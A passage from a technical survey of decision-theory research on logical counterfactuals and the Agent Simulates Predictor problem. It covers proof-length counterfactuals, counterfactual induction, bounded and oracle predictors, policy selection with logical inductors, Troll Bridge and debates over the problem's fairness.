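Eisenstat found a counterexample to this approach too, and LaVictoire added a note to his post saying that the revived conjecture fails. The counterexample needs a sentence X that is unrelated to the decision and has no short proof or refutation. For instance, X could be the claim that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7, which nobody knows how to settle with a short proof.

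```
def U():
    if A() == a:
        if X: return 10
        else: return 0
    return 5

def A():
    for each string s of at most L symbols:
        if s is a valid PA proof of "A()=a → U()=10":
            return a
    return b
```

The agent finds no proof. If it did, it would take action a, and one could turn that proof into a fairly short proof of X. So the agent takes b and gets 5. Intuitively, a would have given it 10 if the digit is a 7 and 0 otherwise.

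Now assume that A()=a and that PA is sound. The agent's code then implies that PA proves "A()=a → U()=10". Since PA is sound, this implication is true, so U()=10. The argument takes only a few lines, while a proof of U()=0 seems to require a long refutation of X. That last claim is only an intuition, because the assumptions contradict each other and could in principle give a short proof of U()=0 by another route. If it is right, U()=10 scores close to 1 whatever the digit is. An observer who relied on the score would conclude that the agent had missed a better payoff, and would be wrong for nine of the ten possible digits.

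Eisenstat's example targets a variant of the conjecture that assumes PA is sound, whereas LaVictoire assumes as axioms only that certain systems are consistent. Consistency is enough for a claim about a digit. If the agent took a, PA would prove both "A()=a" and "A()=a → U()=10", and therefore that the digit is a 7. If the digit were not 7, PA could also prove that by calculating it, so PA would be inconsistent.

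One commenter at first accepted the answer given by the score, then recognised that it relied on the same backward reasoning that had made the original conjecture fail. The commenter considered replacing every copy of the agent's code in U() with the action a and running the result. This gives the intuitive answer here but misses programs that make the same decision with different code. Some reasoning from actions back to mathematical facts seems necessary to link such programs, so the commenter kept proof length as the best available candidate. The need to link them is a good reason to allow some backward reasoning, but it doesn't justify this case, because the digit of π isn't the output of a program related to the agent and nothing the agent does could change it.

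### Prices for impossible assumptions

A later scheme, counterfactual induction, builds proof length into a market. It modifies logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences that haven't yet been proved or refuted. In logical induction, simulated traders buy and sell shares in sentences, and an algorithm sets the prices so that no trader from a broad class can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

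Counterfactual induction sets separate prices for each set of assumptions. With a logical inductor's ordinary prices, one would calculate a counterfactual by dividing the price of "A()=a and U()=u" by the price of "A()=a". But a logical inductor can learn from a pattern that "A()=a" is false long before anyone refutes it. Both prices are then close to zero, and traders can change their ratio at almost no cost.

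The bets also have to pay something even when the assumptions are impossible. The obvious rule for setting the value of a share fails when the sentence being bet on is unrelated to the assumptions. Let B be a finite set of assumptions. The rule values a share in φ at the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from B and φ together, divided by the length of the shortest such proof from B alone. If these lengths are 100 and 10,000, the share is worth 0.01, since φ fits badly with B. But if φ has nothing to do with B, neither φ nor ¬φ makes a contradiction easier to reach, so both shares are worth 1, although exactly one of the two sentences ought to hold.

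The scheme therefore uses the ratio, with a slightly adjusted denominator, only as an upper limit. Any values between 0 and 1 are allowed if they respect this limit and four other conditions:

- The values of φ and ¬φ add up to 1.
- Sentences that are equivalent by simple propositional logic, given B, have the same value.
- B itself has the value 1.
- "φ or ψ" is worth at most as much as φ and ψ together.

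These values need not form a probability distribution. Suppose exactly one of four events happens, and every statement that narrows it down to one, two or three particular events is worth 1/2. These values satisfy the conditions on sums. Four of these statements rule out just one event each. Under any probability distribution, the prices of these four add up to 3, but the shares are worth only 2 in total, so a trader could sell one share of each and always gain 1. To avoid this loss, the market must also be able to set prices that don't form a probability distribution.

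The sequel, *Counterfactual Induction Algorithm Sketch Fixpoint Proof*, outlines a way to find suitable prices. The method combines the traders' orders into one "supertrader" and applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Around the fixed point there should be a range of prices at which one can verify that traders earn only a tiny amount. The sketch leaves the prices' other properties for later analysis. Suitable values also may not always exist. The scheme's author expected them to, but could show it only without the condition on "φ or ψ".

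Even a complete proof would guarantee only that traders can't exploit the prices, not that the prices describe real counterfactuals. In the world with the digit of π, let B contain A()=a and the axioms needed for the short proof of U()=10. Adding U()=0 to B then gives a contradiction with a very short proof, while a contradiction from B alone presumably takes a very long one. The upper limit forces the value of U()=0 close to zero whatever the digit is, so the market would settle its bets in favour of the same wrong answer that LaVictoire's score gives.

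### Proposition graphs

Donald Hobson tried to make proof length less dependent on the choice of notation. In his version of logic, propositions are the points of an infinite graph, and a line joins two of them if a single rewriting rule turns one into the other. For example, one rule replaces φ with ¬¬φ. A proof of φ is a walk from "true" to φ. He extended the idea to theories about numbers and defined when two theories are trivial rewordings of each other. He hoped that considering all equivalent theories, with more weight on the simpler ones, would lead to a less arbitrary notion of counterfactual. The first three posts of his series set out these ideas but do not yet define the counterfactuals.

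Another author used the graph to attempt the kind of surgery that Eisenstat found missing from logic. Changing a single proposition isn't enough, because the old proofs can avoid it by using its double negation. The author instead proposed choosing a set of propositions that every proof of the conclusion has to pass through, blocking the usual inferences into that set, and changing some of its members from true to false. One can then check whether the conclusion or its negation can still be reached. The choice of set determines which facts stay fixed when the action changes, but the author couldn't find a way to make that choice for a single assumption, such as "A()=a".

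### Where proof length still helps

Proof length remains a useful guide when the payoff of each action follows easily from the code of U() and it is hard to prove which action the agent takes. In such worlds, the proof of the real counterfactual doesn't use the agent's code, so it would still be valid if any other program replaced A(). Both of Eisenstat's misleading proofs do use that code, because they have to infer facts about the search from the action. Checking whether a short proof of a consequence depends on the agent's code is therefore more informative than comparing its length with that of a competing proof.

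This check would be too strict for Newcomb's problem, where a proof linking the agent's choice to the forecast may need the agent's code. Proof length would give the right answer there only if the statement "if the agent does a, the predictor forecasts a" had a short proof, which isn't guaranteed. One participant in the 2015 discussion thought it would be easier to solve problems with bounded predictors directly than to define logical counterfactuals first, because one can at least tell whether the agent has won in those problems.

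## What happens when agent and predictor differ in computing power?

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. When the predictor is a prover with a limit of N symbols, its forecast is a search for a proof:

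```
def Predictor():
    for each string s of at most N symbols:
        if s is a valid proof of "A()=1":
            return 1000000
    return 0

def U():
    if A() == 1: return Predictor()
    return Predictor() + 1000
```

Action 1 is taking only the opaque box, and action 2 is taking both boxes. The agent and the predictor both search for proofs in PA unless otherwise stated.

A one-line program that always returns 1 gets the million as soon as N is large enough to allow the short proof that it returns 1. Slepnev doesn't count this as a solution because he wants a single agent program that also succeeds when, for example, the two actions swap numbers, or when the predictor's copy of the agent has extra comments in its code.

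### What the predictor's limit must cover

If the predictor ran the agent's code to the end, the code of U() would show that action 1 goes with a full box. With a limit on proof length, the agent must also prove that the predictor's search would succeed, so the length of the shortest proof of "A()=1" matters. No post on these problems seems to calculate that length, but it follows from results already given.

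Consider an agent that acts on a single proof:

```
def A():
    for each string s of at most L symbols:
        if s is a valid proof of "A()=1 → U()=1000000":
            return 1
    return 2
```

Suppose the agent finds a proof of "A()=1 → U()=1000000" with at most L symbols. PA can verify this proof in at most E(L) symbols, where E is the proof expansion function, and a few more lines from the agent's code then give "A()=1". A predictor whose N is slightly above E(L) will find this proof of "A()=1" and fill the box. So the statement is true if it has a proof of at most L symbols, and PA can verify this for all L at once. By the bounded Löb theorem, the proof exists when L is large, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

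A limit of E(L) is more than the predictor needs. The length of the proof the agent finds grows only with the number of digits of L, so some fixed power of lg L is enough for N, and the predictor's limit can be far below the agent's.

Slepnev's loop from 2010, which takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved, is harder to predict. It takes one box only if it finds a proof that this pays $1,000,000 and finds no proof of a higher payoff, such as $1,001,000 for taking both. A proof that it takes one box must therefore also show that its search for a higher payoff failed. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and L = 1,000, a transcript of that search covers about 10^1,700 strings. A proof that writes out the memory again at each step would have roughly the square of that number of symbols, or 10^3,400. For the agent that acts on a single proof, a little over 10,000 symbols would be enough,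 given the same L and an illustrative E(n) = 10n.

A shorter certificate might argue that PA would contain a contradiction if the agent had found a proof of $1,001,000. That contradiction would include the predictor's own proof of "A()=1", so the predictor would need a proof shorter than N to rule out contradictions longer than N. It is an open question whether PA has such short proofs of its own bounded consistency.

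If N does cover the transcript, the loop succeeds without Löb's theorem. PA has a short proof that if the agent returns 1, a transcript of its run proves that it does, so the predictor fills the box. The agent therefore proves "A()=1 → U()=1000000". It can't prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, because acting on that proof would make the predictor's proof of "A()=1" false. So the agent takes one box.

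A model by Patrick LaVictoire gives the same result as this calculation. His predictor searches PA proofs without limit until it proves that the agent takes one box or that it takes both. The agent searches proofs up to a length limit in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound. It looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the action named in the first proof it finds. If the limit is large enough, the agent takes one box and the predictor fills it. The predictor's proof is a trace of the agent's run, the long certificate just described.

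LaVictoire's agent needs ZFC because his predictor accepts a proof of either choice. The agent has to rule out that the predictor stops at a false proof that the agent takes both boxes, and PA can't rule out false proofs of unlimited length. The predictor in the program above looks only for proofs of "A()=1", so PA is enough for the agent.

### When the agent can compute the forecast

In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a version now known as Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP), in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Slepnev published it on LessWrong in 2011 with Drescher's permission. Drescher wrote there that he had distilled ASP from Prisoner's Dilemmas with a similar difficulty, which Wei Dai and others had already discussed.

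Drescher's predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power instead of running the agent, while the agent can simulate the predictor in full. The agent therefore works out what the predictor did, treats it as fixed, and takes both boxes because that pays $1,000 more either way. The predictor can follow this reasoning in outline, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, although an agent that predictably took one box would have got $1,000,000.

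In the program above, this happens to Slepnev's loop when L is large enough for a transcript of the predictor's search, which is exponentially long in N. The agent can then trace the search and prove that the predictor returns some amount X. This gives it proofs that taking one box pays X and taking both pays X + $1,000, so it takes both. X is 0, because the predictor would have returned $1,000,000 only if it had found a proof of "A()=1", which is false.

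Slepnev's own model of 2011 gives the predictor an advantage in addition to its smaller limit. The predictor looks for a proof of either action, and its proof system includes an axiom that the agent's system is consistent. It can then reason as follows:

1. The agent has enough time to simulate the predictor, so it will find proofs that one box pays X and both pay X + 1,000, for some X.
2. If the agent takes one box anyway, it must have found another proof, that one box pays more than X + 1,000.
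3. It would then really take one box, and the two proofs about that action would contradict each other.
4. The agent's system is consistent, so the agent takes both boxes.

The predictor doesn't need to know X for this argument, so it doesn't need to simulate itself. It predicts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty.

One commenter objected that without the extra axiom, the predictor would find no proof of the agent's action. This is correct for Slepnev's agent. Taking the highest provable payoff works like a chicken rule with a limit slightly below L. Since L is far above N, PA has no proof of "A()=2" with at most N symbols. With the extra axiom, the predictor's proof is in a system the agent doesn't search.

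Another reader noticed that the model doesn't specify what the predictor does when it finds no proof. If it filled the box in that case, a predictor without the extra axiom would give the agent $1,001,000. The program above leaves the box empty by default, so the agent gets $1,000 with or without the axiom.

LaVictoire's second model swaps the proof systems of his first. The predictor now searches ZFC proofs up to a length limit, and the agent can consult an oracle about all PA proofs. If the predictor fills the opaque box, PA can prove this by tracing the predictor's computation, so the agent proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and takes them. If the predictor leaves it empty, the agent proves that taking both pays $1,000, finds nothing better, and again takes both. ZFC has short proofs of all this, so the predictor proves that the agent takes both boxes, and it leaves the opaque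 box empty.

A commenter points out that in both Slepnev's and LaVictoire's models, the agent's proof system can't prove that the predictor's is consistent. So the agent may be right to take both boxes, since it has no reason to trust the prediction. The commenter still worries that the agent proves "one box pays $0" but not "one box pays $1,000,000". If there is no fact about what one box would have paid, the agent should prove both sentences or neither.

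Trusting the predictor wouldn't be enough, though. In the version where both search for proofs in PA, an agent with a large enough L can prove that every proof the predictor could find is correct. It can therefore prove that it will never get $1,001,000. But it can also trace the predictor's computation and prove that the box is empty, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 and taking only that box yields nothing.

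The agent that acts on a single proof of $1,000,000 doesn't have this problem, even when L is large enough to trace the predictor, because it never looks for a proof of $1,001,000. The two agents compare as follows for large L:

| Agent | N covers a transcript of the agent's run | L covers a transcript of the predictor's run |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box if it proves that this pays $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000, if N is above a certain power of lg L |
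| Takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Having more computing power than the predictor doesn't have to make the agent do worse. The agent loses money when it uses that power to prove what is in the box before choosing. But an agent that looks only for a proof that it will get $1,000,000 does worse in other worlds. For example, if somebody fills the opaque box whatever the agent does, the agent still leaves behind the $1,000 in the other box.

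### A predictor that runs the agent

Slepnev also studied a limited predictor problem, for which he gave Wei Dai much of the credit. This predictor runs the agent for N steps, where N now counts steps of computation instead of symbols in a proof. If the agent hasn't finished by then, the predictor assumes it will take both boxes. An agent that needs more than N steps therefore loses the million even if it ends up taking one box.

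An agent with a halting oracle does well if the predictor can also run the agent's oracle calls. Each call takes one step, so the agent finishes quickly, and its oracle can confirm this. If N is above the agent's running time, the agent takes one box because it proves that the predictor forecasts correctly.

Without an oracle, an agent that searches through proofs fails for most values of N, the number of steps for which the predictor runs the agent. The predictor's code contains N, and any proof about the world has to quote that code. If N is algorithmically random, meaning that it has no description much shorter than its digits, the proof has more than about lg N bits. There are about N strings of that length, so the search takes more than N steps, and the predictor stops running the agent before it finds a proof. For example, if N has 100 random binary digits, it is less than 2^100, but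 the agent has to go through more than 2^100 strings to reach a proof.

Numbers with a short definition let the agent take one box in more cases. Slepnev adapted his earlier agent that has no fixed proof limit and looks for refutations of up to 10^L symbols, where L is the length of the longest proof it used. The new version also reasons about its own running time. It looks for proofs of what it will receive if it returns a given action within g(L) steps, where g(L) limits its total running time. It takes one box whenever N is larger than g(L), where L is the length of the proof that the predictor's forecast is correct.

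But g(L) is doubly exponential. If that proof has 1,000 symbols, the search for refutations covers up to about 50^(10^1000) strings. A predictor with N = 10^(10^100) would stop long before the agent finished. N = 3^^^3 would be large enough, and it takes only a few symbols to write.

A reader asked whether the agent's proof has to mention the agent's running time, since any proof about the payoff must take the predictor's limit into account anyway. Slepnev wasn't sure, and they eventually agreed that there was no obvious short proof that left the running time out.

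Slepnev drew a broader idea from this agent, that a program can choose how long to run the same way it chooses an action. It proves what would follow from returning a certain value within a certain time, then returns that value within that time. Such a program could deliberately waste time if that raised its payoff. The limited predictor problem doesn't require this, because finishing earlier never lowers the payoff.

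In ASP, the predictor can predict an agent that runs for far more than N steps, as long as the agent's choice has a proof of at most N symbols. One example is the agent that acts on a single proof that it will get $1,000,000. Stopping early still helps, because writing out a short run step by step gives a short proof of its result.

### Ignoring what a long proof shows

In a comment on Slepnev's 2011 post, a reader asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than N leads to only $1,000. The reader imagined proofs that take their own length as a premise, which would let the agent compare the payoffs of relying on short and long proofs. In this scenario, the agent would then act on a short proof and get $1,000,000.

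Another commenter replied that the agent could find such a proof but had no way to act on it. Finding a long proof does no harm in itself, but the agent would then have to ignore it, and the existing decision rules take every proof into account. Slepnev said he would like a decision theory to do this automatically when the situation calls for it, but that his formal agent didn't.

A Prisoner's Dilemma player who has a halting oracle is in the same position when facing an opponent without one. One commenter imagined starting to simulate the opponent and then realising that he must not look at the result.

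A designer could set L low, but the agent would then miss good actions in worlds where the honest proofs are long. The agent also can't always avoid the simulation. If it must also report what the predictor did, it has to choose its boxes early and work out the report later. One commenter suggested that an agent could look for ways to divide its output into pieces and choose each piece separately, early enough for the predictor to follow. He expected difficulties if the agent had to prove in advance that its later report would be correct.

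One algorithm for the Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) problem uses estimated probabilities of mathematical statements. A reader suspected that it might take both boxes even if it assigned a high probability to the predictor's axioms being consistent, because it might treat taking both boxes as evidence that the axioms are inconsistent. The designer had no proof that this couldn't happen.

### Stronger oracles

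The trouble that starts with unequal limits disappears if both sides have the same oracle, but oracles can also differ in strength. LaVictoire's *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, repeats his two models with no limits.

An ordinary halting oracle can settle any Π₁ sentence, which claims that every number passes some test that a program can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture and the consistency of PA are both Π₁ sentences. The oracle settles such a sentence by determining whether a program that searches for a counterexample ever stops. A second-level oracle determines whether a program that can consult an ordinary halting oracle ever stops.

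PA+Π₁ is PA with every true Π₁ sentence added as an axiom. A second-level oracle can determine what PA+Π₁ proves, while a halting oracle can determine what ZFC proves. ZFC has the stronger assumptions, because it proves that PA+Π₁ is sound. But PA+Π₁ can settle questions that ZFC leaves open, such as whether ZFC is consistent.

A lemma connects the two systems. If φ is built from Π₁ sentences with "and", "or" and "not", ZFC proves that φ is equivalent to "PA+Π₁ proves φ". One direction holds because ZFC proves PA+Π₁ sound. The other holds because every true Π₁ sentence is an axiom of PA+Π₁, and PA+Π₁ can refute any false one by checking a counterexample. "The agent takes one box" is such a sentence when the agent chooses based on which proofs exist in ZFC.

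If the agent uses ZFC with a halting oracle and the predictor uses PA+Π₁ with a second-level oracle, the lemma lets the agent prove that the predictor forecasts correctly. The agent therefore takes one box and gets $1,000,000. If they swap systems, ZFC proves that the agent will take both boxes whatever the forecast. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000 even though it has the better oracle.

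A better oracle therefore doesn't solve the agent's problem, and ASP doesn't depend on a particular limit on proof length. The agent loses whenever it can establish what the predictor forecast and the predictor can still prove how the agent will respond.

### Choosing a policy early

The forum post *Predictable Exploration* suggested a different approach, using the logical inductors described earlier, whose market prices serve as probabilities for mathematical sentences. The agent runs the market briefly and uses the early prices to choose a policy, which is a rule for turning later prices into an action. It then runs the market for longer and applies the policy. Abram Demski worked out the idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017).

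Pₙ denotes the prices after n steps. The agent first computes the prices at a much earlier step, f(n), and uses them to estimate the expected payoff of each policy on a list. It then picks the policy with the highest estimate and runs it with access to Pₙ. The list has to grow slowly with n, because otherwise the policy with the highest estimate would tend to be one whose payoff the early prices overestimate.

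In Demski's version of ASP, the agent can compute Pₙ, but the predictor can compute only Pₘ for some smaller m. The predictor might fill the box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. An agent that chose its action directly from Pₙ could see what the predictor had done and would take both boxes. If the agent instead chooses a policy using the prices at an earlier stage f(n), and f(n) is far enough below m, the predictor can work out which policy it chose. Those early prices don't yet contain the forecast, but they reflect that it will depend on the policy. The best policy is therefore to take one box with a probability slightly above 95%, which yields about $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead fills the box in proportion to its confidence, the best policy is always to take one box.

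The same method helps an agent whose creator will run it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. It will choose to plant if it chooses its policy before it has worked out that it exists. The method fails if the agent starts with axioms or sense data that imply its existence, because even an early choice is then too late.

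Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" that gives no insight, because its success depends on f. The agent has to choose its policy late enough that the prices are sensible, but before they include information it would do better to ignore. With a slower-growing f, the agent can handle more problems but takes longer to learn good policies. Demski offers no principle for choosing f, and his results describe only what happens as n grows without limit.

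Richard Ngo suggested in a comment on the post that the agent could use an even earlier market state to decide how to use the early one. This lets the agent choose part of its own timetable, but somebody still has to decide when it makes the earliest choice.

No choice of f seems to solve the Troll Bridge problem. An agent wants to cross a bridge and, like many learning agents, occasionally picks an action at random to learn what happens. A troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of such a random choice. Suppose the early market has a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. If the agent still crosses, the choice must have been random, because crossing didn't look best, so the troll blows up the bridge. So if crossing provably leads to an explosion, it does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and the agent crosses only at random. A slower f only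 delays this, since the early market will eventually find the proof. Demski credits the main ideas to "Sam" and says he hadn't checked the proof sketch in detail, though he was fairly sure of the conclusion.

A comment under *Predictable Exploration* explains why an agent probably can't copy policy selection with proofs by letting a search with a small limit choose how to use a search with a large one. Suppose the predictor searches PA+1, which is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, for a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent searches PA and has far more time. If it used only a small part of that time, it could prove that taking one box now would give the predictor a short proof to find. It would then take one box and get the million, without having to know whether PA+1 is sound.

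But this agent would always stop early, even in problems where more thinking pays. It should stop early only when it can prove that stopping is better, and that requires two things at the same proof length:

- The search must still be short enough for the agent to prove that the predictor could follow its choice.
- The search must already be long enough for the agent to prove that the predictor makes no false forecasts. Otherwise it can't rule out that thinking longer would get it the contents of both boxes.

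According to the comment, the bounded Löb theorem makes it very unlikely that any proof length meets both conditions. The comment gives no proof, but Pudlák's work on bounded consistency supports the suspicion. To show that the predictor makes no false forecasts, the agent needs a PA proof that PA+1 has no proof of a contradiction up to roughly the predictor's length limit. Pudlák conjectures that the length of such PA proofs isn't polynomial in that limit. If he is right, the agent can generally trust the predictor only after searching far beyond N, and by then the agent's choice is probably too hard for the predictor to prove.

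A logical inductor doesn't need such a proof. It can come to trust a stronger proof system after that system's results repeatedly turn out right, so according to the comment, there should be a suitable period between the two deadlines. Policy selection with an inductor therefore doesn't provide a bounded proof-searching agent that solves ASP.

### Is the problem fair to the agent?

No decision theory can do well in every problem, because a problem can punish everyone who uses that theory. Chris Leong asked in *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* whether ASP is unfair in this way. The standard defence of Newcomb's problem in functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory, is that the forecast depends only on what the agent decides, not on the agent's internal details. Leong accepted this defence for Newcomb's problem but doubted that it covers ASP, where the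 predictor can forecast only agents whose algorithms are simple enough.

Suppose the predictor searches only for proofs of at most N symbols. Two agents can both take one box, but if only one of them can be proved to do so within that limit, that agent gets $1,000,000 and the other gets nothing. The payoff therefore depends on something about the agents' code besides the action they take.

The objection to the predictor's extra axiom in Slepnev's model is also about fairness. The commenter who raised it noted that giving the agent a matching axiom, that the predictor's system is consistent, would make both systems inconsistent. Each would prove the other's consistency and through it its own, which a consistent system can't do, by Gödel's second theorem. So only one side can have such an axiom. However, the agent also loses in the version where both use PA and the predictor leaves the box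 empty by default, so the axiom can't fully explain why the agent loses.

One reply to Leong was that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and that ASP came from bargaining. It describes a game where a human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human knows the agent can predict her perfectly, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since any higher number would get it nothing. The human therefore gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though only the agent can predict the other player.

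Leong answered that real problems can be unfair. In some games, players have a reason to remove anyone who becomes too capable. He didn't find it surprising that better prediction can hurt an agent that deals with other agents.

His critic then asked what the label was for, since there would be no reason to exclude ASP if some decision theory could handle it without doing worse elsewhere. An agent could perhaps first work out what kind of problem it faces and then apply the theory that suits it. Leong had expected that success in ASP would mean failure elsewhere, but by then he was drafting a similar idea, which allowed some rewards for an agent's internal workings to count as fair. Classifying the problem first doesn't answer the objection to small proof searches, though. The predictor would also have to follow that step, so it has to be short, but recognising that a problem is like ASP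 may take a long search.

Another participant had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems for updateless agents: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. None includes programs without an oracle, and ASP doesn't translate into any of them. He agreed that ASP doesn't seem fair in spirit, but he had found no definition of fairness for programs without an oracle and called the question open.

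Another reply is that ASP looks fair when it is repeated. Suppose the agent and the predictor face a long series of such problems, and both can work out everything that happened in the earlier ones. If the predictor is a logical inductor, it eventually learns the agent's policy from the agent's behaviour, whatever the agent's source code. The payoff then depends only on the policy, as the usual standard of fairness requires.

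But repetition also changes the incentives. An agent that cares about later rounds has a reason to take one box now, so that the predictor learns to expect it. That reason disappears if the agent expects no more such problems or cares little about the future. It can again gain $1,000 by taking both boxes once the forecast is settled, and a predictor that has its source code may foresee that it will.
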